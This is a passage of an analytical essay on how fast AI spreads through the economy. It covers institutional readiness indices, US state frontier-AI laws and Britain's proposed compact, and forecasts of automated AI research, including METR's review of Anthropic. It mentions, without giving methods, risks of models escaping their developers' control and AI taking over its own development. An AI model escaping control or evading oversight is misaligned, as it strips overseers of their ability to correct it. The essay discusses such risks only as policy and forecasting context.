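He adds that slow adoption can hold back the technology itself. Developers have already trained their models on most of the useful text on the internet, so he thinks AI must now learn by doing, which it can do only where people use it. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, illustrates this by comparing AlphaZero with Waymo. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, while Waymo had to test each improvement to its cars on real roads and needed about twenty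 years. The argument is convincing for driving and probably for medicine. It is much weaker for work that a program can check, where METR's time horizons have been doubling every few months before most of the economy has adopted AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that people have adopted AI especially fast. One survey found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If it made them 25% faster during those hours, it raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875%. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) later separated deployment, which can be instant, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use a product and what for. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. A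 majority of American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

Brooks reaches a similar conclusion from four time scales. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. By his count, the neural networks behind today's language models took sixty years. Hype moves much faster, and people who can't tell it from research expect everything to change at once. His rules of thumb are that software takes twenty years to spread and that a technology takes over fifty to reshape the economy. Hardware spreads even more slowly than software, and Brooks thinks both are slow because winning a few dozen happy customers is far easier than supplying and supporting millions.

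Electricity seems to have raised factory productivity sooner than his fifty-year rule implies. Motors provided only 5% of factory drive in 1899, about the earliest their use could be called large-scale, and productivity surged twenty to thirty years later. If we count from ChatGPT's release in 2022, fifty years would put AI's surge in 2072, while electricity's pace would put it in the 2040s or early 2050s. His software example, Microsoft's slow adoption of Linux, is also odd, because Microsoft was selling a rival operating system and had more reason to resist than almost any other company.

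### Why AI might be faster

Most firms can use AI without a new building, through computers and internet connections they already have, while a handful of companies pay for the data centres. This removes much of the delay that David and Wright describe, since an accountancy firm can adopt AI before its office needs replacing. Its old databases and habits still work well enough, and replacing them can be slow and expensive, but they are easier to change gradually than a factory built around drive shafts.

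Adoption also looks fast by some measures. The survey that found 40% of adults using generative AI within two years of its mass release compared this with 20% for personal computers after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a PC was expensive and a chatbot is free to try. They also discount ChatGPT's hundred million users in two months, because curious people will try anything with enough publicity, and the number had apparently only doubled a year later. They concede that AI feels faster for a good reason. People used to hear about the internet years before they could afford it, but now they have to decide whether to use a new AI feature on the day it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion slightly faster.

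*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that surveys of adults leave out the software through which companies use AI directly, and probably miss the heaviest users. That seems right, and it matters more as agents work for hours without anybody typing. Hours of human use were a reasonable measure for a chatbot in 2024, but they could be close to zero for an agent that does a great deal of work overnight.

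The strongest reason to expect a shorter delay is that AI may build its own complements. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, so owners had to wait for engineers to work out new designs and for other engineers to learn them. A capable AI agent can write the code that connects it to a firm's records, test that code, and draft instructions for the staff. The same essay reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had written about 90% of its own code. If AI can do much of the adapting, adaptation should get faster as AI improves, which never happened with steam.

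Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the worst bottlenecks lie outside the technology, so a better design can't remove them. American air traffic controllers still depend on equipment from the middle of the 20th century, although the problems this causes are well known. They also find that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier technology had already made quick. In law and some other fields, rivals may use the extra capacity against one another. If lawyers on both sides of a lawsuit become productive enough to produce twice as many documents, their clients are no better off.

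How far laws and organisations can adapt depends partly on their own readiness. But the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself, and that if they are wrong, it will probably be about everything at once. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It mainly objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI. That is a fair point about the nature of AI, but it doesn't help a forecaster date a change in the economy, because institutions are part of what has to change. The objection would matter a great deal if AI could bring about a transition without first spreading through the economy.

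### Which history?

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that such disputes depend less on technical facts than on how people view history. They call those who expect AI to remake society transformationalists, and those who doubt it sceptics. The two camps disagree about questions that technical knowledge of current models can't settle: whether a mind needs a biological body, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and what shape technological progress takes over the long run.

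In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and drew up a "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that progress would become practically vertical by 2025 at the latest. In Kurzweil's more careful version, every technology's growth curve eventually levels off, but a new technology with a steeper curve takes over. Someone who accepts this can agree with Crafts about steam and David about electricity and still expect AI to be much faster, because steam and electricity are each only one curve in the series.

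The expected delay depends on which technologies AI is compared with. *AI is Not Normal Technology* compares AI instead with social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off within years. But people could use those products with little adaptation, and none of them changed the economy as much as electricity did. Crafts thinks computers affected productivity quite quickly. They added about 0.7 percentage points a year to American productivity growth from 1974 to 1990, nearly twice what steam added in Britain at its peak. Still, the lags of eighty years for steam and forty for electricity are too few to establish a pattern that would give twenty years for computers and ten for AI, particularly since steam's lag falls to ten years if it is counted from the introduction of a better boiler.

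Comparing the causes of delay is more useful than comparing the technologies. AI mostly avoids the main cause of electricity's delay, which was that old factories still worked. It partly shares steam's problem, because a system too unreliable for a job is in much the same position as Watt's engine in a Manchester mill, and that wait should end when the technology improves. AI also needs complements, as the earlier technologies did, although it may be able to supply some of them. A delay of forty years therefore looks too long for office work. Five to twenty years seems more plausible, with a longer wait wherever the law requires a person to be responsible. That range is a judgement rather than a measurement.

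### What AI had done by late 2026

AI should affect software first, since it is good at coding and programmers adopt tools quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed didn't rise. The developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller changes, so this doesn't prove that they produced twice as much value. But it does show that the firm changed how it works within months.

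According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Kunal Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how both figures could be true. If coding is a share *s* of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, then:

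growth in releases = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/2.8)

This comes to 1.3 when *s* is about 0.36, so the figures fit if coding is a little over a third of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. To get more, firms would have to speed up reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. This looks much like the stage when factories had electric motors but kept their shafts. The calculation is rough, because 180% was the largest effect and some of the extra activity may have been trivial. The download figures also suggest that nobody wants the extra software, in which case faster releases wouldn't help much.

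So far, AI's clearest effect on the economy as a whole has come from building it rather than using it. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated in November that data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the boom in share prices. The effect is small for so much construction because most of the money goes on imports. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". In Britain's railway boom, investors also paid for the main trunk routes before railways made their largest contribution to productivity. Investment in AI may not lead to similar gains, since investors can also build things that never make a return.

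Surveys of firms are consistent with Furman's view. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms were using AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That forecast could be too high or too low, especially as they answered before the models of late 2026 came out. But it would mean a gain of nearly half a percentage point a year, already slightly more than steam contributed annually in its best two decades.

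## What would count as maturity for institutions?

Most of the firms in that survey used AI and saw no effect from it. The models of the time may not have been good enough, but many of the firms probably weren't ready to use them either. A hospital that wants AI to check chest X-rays needs digital images that the software can read, radiologists who know when to overrule it, and a rule about who is liable when it misses a tumour. Without these, the hospital will get little out of even excellent software.

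To limit the harm, the hospital also needs somebody who tests the software on the hospital's own patients, records the tumours it misses and has the authority to switch it off. But the hospital can start using the software without any of this. An institution that is bad at limiting AI's harms may therefore not be delayed at all, unlike one that is bad at using AI, which gets the benefits late.

The exception is where the law requires permission first. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the trials, so a shortage of reviewers would delay the drug. California's permits for driverless cars work similarly. Nobody needs a permit to release a new language model there, or to use one for most office work. Forecasters who expect transformative AI to come late because "society isn't ready" should say what society isn't ready to do,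 because a lack of trained staff is a reason to expect a delay, while a lack of safety inspectors usually isn't.

### Electronic health records

American hospitals took decades to replace paper records after working electronic systems existed. Doctors at the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis began using one in 1972. In 1991 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government, called for electronic records to become standard within ten years. In 2008 only about 9% of general hospitals had at least a basic system.

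Congress changed this with the HITECH Act of February 2009, part of the stimulus package it passed during the financial crisis. The government paid hospitals and doctors to adopt approved systems from 2011, and from 2015 it cut Medicare payments to those that hadn't. The share of hospitals with at least a basic system rose from 16% in 2010 to 84% in 2015.

The health researchers Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha tested whether the payments caused the rise in adoption by using hospitals that didn't qualify, such as psychiatric hospitals, as a comparison. After the payments began, adoption rose by about 14 percentage points a year among hospitals that qualified and by about 3 points among those that didn't. The two groups differ in other ways, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the payments.

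Some of the long wait before 2009 must have been for better and cheaper software. But a hospital also paid the whole cost of a system while insurers and patients got much of the benefit, and better software would not have fixed that. A forecaster who tracked the technology could not have predicted the surge, because its date depended on a banking crisis and a vote in Congress.

Hospitals that had the systems also did not always use them well. In 2015 only about a quarter of hospitals could find, send and receive records electronically and add outside records to their own, but by 2023 about 70% could. A 2016 study led by Christine Sinsky found that doctors spent almost two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients. One of the first popular uses of AI in American medicine, fifty years after Regenstrief, was writing the notes that these systems require.

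### Scoring an organisation

Most scales of organisational maturity descend from the Capability Maturity Model, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed around 1990 to help the Pentagon judge software contractors. At level 1, a project's success depends on who works on it. By level 3 the firm has a standard written process, and at level 5 it measures that process and keeps improving it. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2026) notes that most versions for AI cover strategy, data, skills, governance and processes. *A Maslow-Inspired Hierarchy of Engagement with AI Model* (2025) describes a version from the consultancy Deloitte, which also has five stages, from "starting" to "transforming".

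There is some evidence that the original scale measured something useful. Donald Harter, Mayuram Krishnan and Sandra Slaughter studied 30 software products that one large company had built over 12 years, and found that products built with more mature processes were of higher quality. No comparable study seems to have tested the AI versions. *Towards a Capability Assessment Model for the Comprehension and Adoption of AI* (2023), for example, proposes a five-level scale but leaves testing it to future work.

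In *Threefold model for AI Readiness* (2025), six Finnish health companies rated themselves on a scale from the research firm Gartner. The ratings matched how the companies described using AI, so they were probably honest, but this doesn't test whether a high rating predicts anything. The highest rating, a 3, came from a company whose whole business relied on AI but which didn't plan to go higher because it was small. It may already have been mature enough for everything it wanted to do, but a scale with the same top level for every company can't show that.

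Scales for responsible use have different weaknesses. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) surveyed companies about their protections against AI's risks and averaged the answers, so good procurement rules could make up for poor monitoring. On NASA's scale, by contrast, a system is only as ready as its least ready part. The survey also asked only about protections against risks that the company had called relevant, so a company that overlooked a risk was not marked down for having no protection against it.

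Other researchers have copied NASA's nine steps. *Quantum Organisational Readiness Levels* (Teitsma, Ahmed and van Velzen, 2025) reviews several such scales, including one that measures how far an organisation has fitted a new technology into its work. At levels 1 and 2, the technology is very different from current practice and nobody knows how to reconcile the two. At level 5 the organisation has a plan for the change, at level 7 it needs only minor changes, and at level 9 the new way of working has replaced the old one. This scale is closer to what a forecaster wants, because it describes the redesign of work, which delayed the gains from electricity.

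An organisation, like a technology, can be ready only for a particular use. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) points out that a hospital can be "AI ready" in general and still lack what one system needs, such as somewhere to refer the patients it flags. It recommends assessing each planned deployment separately. This is sensible for a hospital, but it leaves a forecaster with thousands of separate readiness levels and no obvious way to combine them.

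### Scoring a country

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* does add things up. It covers 174 countries as of 2023 and averages four scores, for digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Each of those is itself an average of indicators, which the IMF puts on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

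If the best country has 50 broadband subscriptions per 100 people and the worst has none, a country with 25 scores 0.5. If the leader then rises to 60, that country's score falls to 0.42 even though its own rate hasn't changed. A score of 1 means only that no country did better, so a country can score 1 without being ready for AI. A forecast based on maturity has to specify what level is required, which this index doesn't do.

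The indicators also include, rather surprisingly, fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the post, on the grounds that they reflect mature communications and good logistics. The regulation and ethics part covers how well the law adapts to digital business models, how effective the government is, and how accountable it is to its citizens. None of the indicators measures whether anybody tests AI systems or investigates accidents, so the index almost entirely measures the ability to use AI. The IMF advises against using the index for ranking, and says that the institutions an economy needs to adopt AI widely are still uncertain.

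The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes a broader index. The 2025 edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), scores 195 governments on 69 indicators under six headings. Two of the headings, governance and resilience, include protecting people's rights and preparing for new risks to security. But the overall score combines these with computing capacity and the strength of the AI industry, so a country could score well while being poorly protected.

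China rose from 23rd place to 8th in that edition. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of what China can do, and think its true position is higher still, since outsiders can see little of how its government uses AI. They also changed what they measured that year. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services, while this one measures how far it can use AI to benefit the public. A forecaster therefore can't treat the 15-place rise as one year's progress. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* scores central governments from their answers to a survey, and has no 2025 data for Germany or the United States.

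Nobody seems to have shown that a high score on any of these indices predicts faster adoption or better results. A fair test would also have to check whether an index predicts these outcomes better than income alone, because rich countries dominate the top of the IMF's index. A World Bank article on countries that score unusually well for their income found only one low-income example, Rwanda.

Health records give reason to doubt that such a test would go well. In a 2006 Commonwealth Fund survey, 98% of Dutch family doctors and 89% of British ones used electronic records, compared with 28% in the United States. The United States didn't lack telephone lines, graduates or software companies, so an index built from these would have missed the main difference, which was probably who paid.

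### Three state laws

For limiting harms, maturity depends on speed. Institutions are mature enough to handle a particular risk if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is serious

California's regulators could bar Waymo from freeways within a week of its latest failures because they already had the power to withdraw permission. The laws on frontier AI (the most capable general models) are much newer and give officials less power.

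California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The laws mainly address catastrophic risk, which they define as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

| Law | Signed | First duties | Later steps |
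|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Yearly public reports on incidents from January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 | Safety frameworks reviewed every year |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Safety frameworks and audits from January 2028, first state report on incidents by January 2029 |

California had tried to move faster in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice, and they reported in June 2025. A California Assembly analysis describes the bill that followed, SB 53, as much narrower than SB 1047 and very light-touch. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report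 critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor negotiated changes and didn't sign them until March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Under the law, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, about six weeks before the law takes effect.

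Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start two years later than those SB 1047 would have required.

AI capabilities will probably change a great deal before then. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every five months or less (ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). If it keeps doubling every five months, AI would be able to complete cyber tasks about 12 times as long when the Illinois audits start as when the governor signed the law, and 64 times as long by the deadline for the first state report. METR estimates a doubling time of 3.6 months for its mostly software tasks, which would make them 32 times and over 300 times as long by the same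 dates. Nobody knows whether either trend will last that long.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the legislators. A duty to publish and follow a safety framework covers each new model, so the law doesn't have to change every time the models do. Companies that already comply in California also won't have to start from nothing in Illinois.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations will become outdated, though. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two thirds each year, as Epoch AI estimates, then a model that just reached the threshold when Newsom signed SB 53 could have an equally capable successor two years later that needed only about a ninth as much. The law would not cover the successor. California's legislators anticipated something like this and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January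 2027, but the legislature would still have to pass them.

The laws are also weak on the other parts of the inequality. Under SB 53, the theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so officials might first hear of a theft after somebody has used the model to hurt people. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same wording. California's attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer the law counts as large. SB 53 gives nobody the power to order a dangerous model off the market. None of the three laws makes a developer wait for approval before releasing a model, so slow enforcement won't hold the technology back.

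### Britain's call for a compact

International agreement takes even longer. Before winning the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) pointed out that there was still no bill more than a year after the election. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that does good rather than harm.

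Burnham hopes that the G20 countries will adopt these as a "Manchester Compact". According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost a year after his speech. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold over that period. Burnham said that the world couldn't wait for the summit, and the institute will publish draft standards sooner. Even a successful compact would be a statement of principles, which each country would have to turn into law.

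He was speaking days after a cyberattack had forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. The government believes the attackers used AI, though the investigation isn't finished. Britain already had a cyber security bill on the way, covering health, energy and water. After the attack, the government promised to add a commitment to review whether the bill's rules should also apply to government services.

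### Collingridge's dilemma

Legislators have a good reason to hesitate as well as bad ones. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Newsom's veto message illustrates the first half of this dilemma. He wrote that California was racing to regulate a technology still in its infancy, and he wanted rules based on better evidence about where it was heading.

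One of Collingridge's cases was lead in petrol. Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that adding lead stopped engines knocking. Car makers then designed engines that needed leaded petrol, and refineries were built to supply it. The United States began phasing out the lead in the 1970s but didn't ban it for road vehicles until 1996.

But this history also counts against the dilemma as Collingridge stated it. Public health experts warned in 1925, when few engines depended on leaded fuel, that lead from exhausts could slowly poison people in cities. Officials let the companies keep selling the fuel because the danger was unproven and the product was valuable. More foresight might not have helped much, and waiting for clear evidence helped the companies.

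Collingridge advised people to choose technologies and policies that they could easily correct once they found a mistake, rather than rely on better forecasting. California's yearly review of its definitions follows this advice, as does Teitsma and colleagues' suggestion that companies preparing for quantum computing shouldn't tie their prototypes to one kind of machine. The approach works only if people can still correct the first serious mistake after it happens and can learn faster than the technology changes, so a yearly review may be too slow for AI.

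Institutions are sometimes ready before the technology is. The mathematician Peter Shor proved in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. America's standards agency, NIST, asked for replacements in 2016 and published the first finished standards in August 2024. Teitsma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which most experts thought a machine able to break a standard form of encryption within a day was 10 to 20 years away. Companies and governments still have to install the new encryption, but they have had a long head start because Shor showed them exactly what to defend against.

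Some of AI's dangers are specific enough to prepare for in this way. The state laws list help with biological weapons, cyberattacks without human supervision and models that escape their developer's control. Officials can set up reporting channels and train inspectors for these now. Preparing for a change in the whole economy is much harder, because nobody can say which jobs or firms it will affect first. Preparing to use AI well is also much harder, because a firm can tidy its data in advance but can't redesign its work around a system whose abilities it doesn't know.

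Institutions depend on methods that researchers haven't yet developed, even for the named dangers. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The auditors who start work in Illinois in 2028 will check whether each company has followed the law and its own safety framework. Even if a company has followed both, the auditors may be unable to tell whether its model is safe.

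## Could AI change the world before it is mature and widely used?

Slow adoption in hospitals and slow lawmaking can delay transformative AI only if it depends on them, and it might not. A system that did the work of AI companies' researchers well could speed up the development of its own successors inside two or three companies, while hospitals were still deciding who is liable for a missed tumour. The main objection to waiting until AI is mature and widely used is that by then these companies might have systems far more capable than anything on sale.

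The objection doesn't refute the weak claim, since the transition still couldn't happen until AI was mature for the use that drives it. But that use would be AI research, where errors do less harm than in most other uses. Researchers expect most of their ideas to fail and run experiments to find the ones that work, so a system that is often wrong can still help them. AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produces better AI, could therefore make substantial progress with systems too unreliable to run a pharmacy.

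### Davidson's feedback model

Better AI does more research, which produces better algorithms and therefore better AI. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, asked whether this loop could keep accelerating without more chips. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which works against acceleration.

Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software doubles when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or makes another improvement that helps research as much. Suppose AI does all the research, so each doubling of the software doubles the number of researchers. If the next doubling needs twice as much work as the last, it takes the same amount of time, and *r*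 is 1. If it needs less than twice as much, *r* is above 1 and progress accelerates. If it needs more, *r* is below 1 and progress slows down.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated *r* in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Their best data came from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. After several adjustments, they settled on a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

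Their simulation starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour, but they expected software to improve only about 8 times as fast, because extra researchers duplicate one another's work and have to share the same chips. In their median case, doubling the labour raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 23%, and 900^0.3 is 7.7. After that initial jump, the pace changes each time software doubles:

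new pace ÷ old pace = 2^(0.3 × (1 − 1/*r*))

| *r* | Change in pace per doubling | Pace after ten doublings, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −27% | 0.04 |
| 1 | none | 1 |
| 1.2 | +3.5% | 1.4 |
| 3.6 | +16% | 4.5 |

So at the median, the initial jump matters much more than the feedback that follows. Even the modest gain in the third row is too high, because the full model also lowers *r* as software approaches its physical limits.

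Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in a single year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, when both chips and software were improving, but the simulation held the number of chips constant. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. It doesn't account for earlier, less capable AI having already made some of the easy improvements, although a version that does gave similar results.

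### How much do experiments depend on chips?

The main dispute is about how far researchers can get without more computing power. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI estimated *r* from what went into OpenAI's research between 2022 and 2025. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff grew 2.3-fold, and training became about three times as efficient each year. In continuous growth rates these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. If computing accounts for two thirds of the research effort and staff for one third, then:

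*r* = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

That figure applies when a company's computing power and staff are both growing. If only the number of AI researchers grows, two thirds of the effort stays fixed, and *r* falls to about 0.32. The same correction brought all their other estimates below 1.

Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already allows for a fixed number of chips, but they gave labour half the weight rather than a third. With a third, their median would be 0.8, so whether progress accelerates or slows depends on this assumption. Ho and Whitfill inferred the weight from how companies divide their research budgets, which works only if markets are competitive. They would rather test it directly, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much each discovers.

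Automation would still speed up software progress if *r* were below 1. With labour's weight at a third, the 900-fold increase in researchers would raise the pace nearly fourfold, and after ten doublings it would still be almost three times the old pace. Ho and Whitfill note that *r* mainly affects the long run. Automation would do very little only if more researchers were useless without more chips, and vice versa.

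Training time is another constraint, since training a large model from scratch takes months. Eth and Davidson think companies could partly offset this delay because better algorithms also speed up training runs and experiments. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model so that a company must train a new system before it benefits from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

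### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For a long time, much of the evidence that AI was speeding up AI research came from asking the researchers. METR (2026) argued in May that Anthropic's survey of its staff was weak evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were crude, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests, but provided benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training efficiency, headcount, computing power and spending on AI agents.

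METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate that the pace doubled (range 1.3 to 3 times) compares October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative to AI, wasn't the cause. But the estimate that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration is a guess, and METR thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

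METR also listed reasons why it might be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. The index gives more weight to tasks with checkable answers, so the pace of progress on vaguer work may not have doubled. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended. Lewis's objection to capability scales also applies. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, which tells us about AI and not just the index only if a point means the same throughout the scale.

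Staff estimates of their own productivity were much higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), employees using the company's best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This may still be consistent with a doubled pace. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, 12 times as much labour makes software progress 12^0.3, or 2.1, times as fast. If software is half of AI progress and the other half is unchanged, the overall pace rises only about 1.55-fold. So the employees could be right about their own work even if AI progress is far less than 12 times as fast. They could also be exaggerating, in which case other factors would have to explain more of the acceleration.

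Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's report, which was originally about 100 pages long. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might give other developers a roadmap. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which makes that judgement easier to trust.

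The episode also shows how far public information can lag. Anthropic had published a report on these risks in August, but METR judged that it understated the acceleration at the time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

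### Ten years of progress in two

Whether the pace stays doubled or keeps rising makes a large difference. Ten years of progress at the old pace takes five years at a constant doubled pace. If the pace starts doubled and doubles again every year, the progress made after *T* years, measured in years at the old pace, is:

progress = 2 × (2^*T* − 1) ÷ 0.693

This reaches ten when *T* is about 2.2. The table gives the same calculation for both ends of METR's range.

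| Pace now, relative to the old pace | Years needed if the pace stays constant | Years needed if the pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

METR's uncertainty about the current pace shifts the timeline by more than four years if the pace stays constant, but by only one year if the pace doubles every year. Annual doubling is an illustration rather than a forecast, and it is much faster than the feedback in Davidson and Houlden's median case. But it would be hard to rule out based on METR's findings. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress within a year, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

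### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The AI Futures Project has kept a careful record of its changes of mind about this. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described AI taking over its own development during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though many readers took the scenario as the group's overall forecast. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the event was as likely as not to have happened, were later because they also gave weight to much later years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and suggested treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

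| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

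The table understates the last shift because it compares different milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than an automated coder, and as late as August Kokotajlo gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Each change had a sensible reason. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that in December 2025 Kokotajlo thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress was going at about 65% of the predicted speed. AI's contribution to research was further behind. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the group's own estimate of it was only 17% of the scenario's prediction for that point.

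By April, Kokotajlo had moved his date earlier for two reasons. New models had kept METR's time horizons growing quickly, so he assumed a faster trend. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but now thought one-year tasks would be enough, according to the AI Futures Project.

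In August the group tried a simpler method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. It takes the gain over working without AI, assumes that this gain keeps doubling at a fixed rate, and works out when it will be large enough:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((required speed-up − 1) ÷ (current speed-up − 1))

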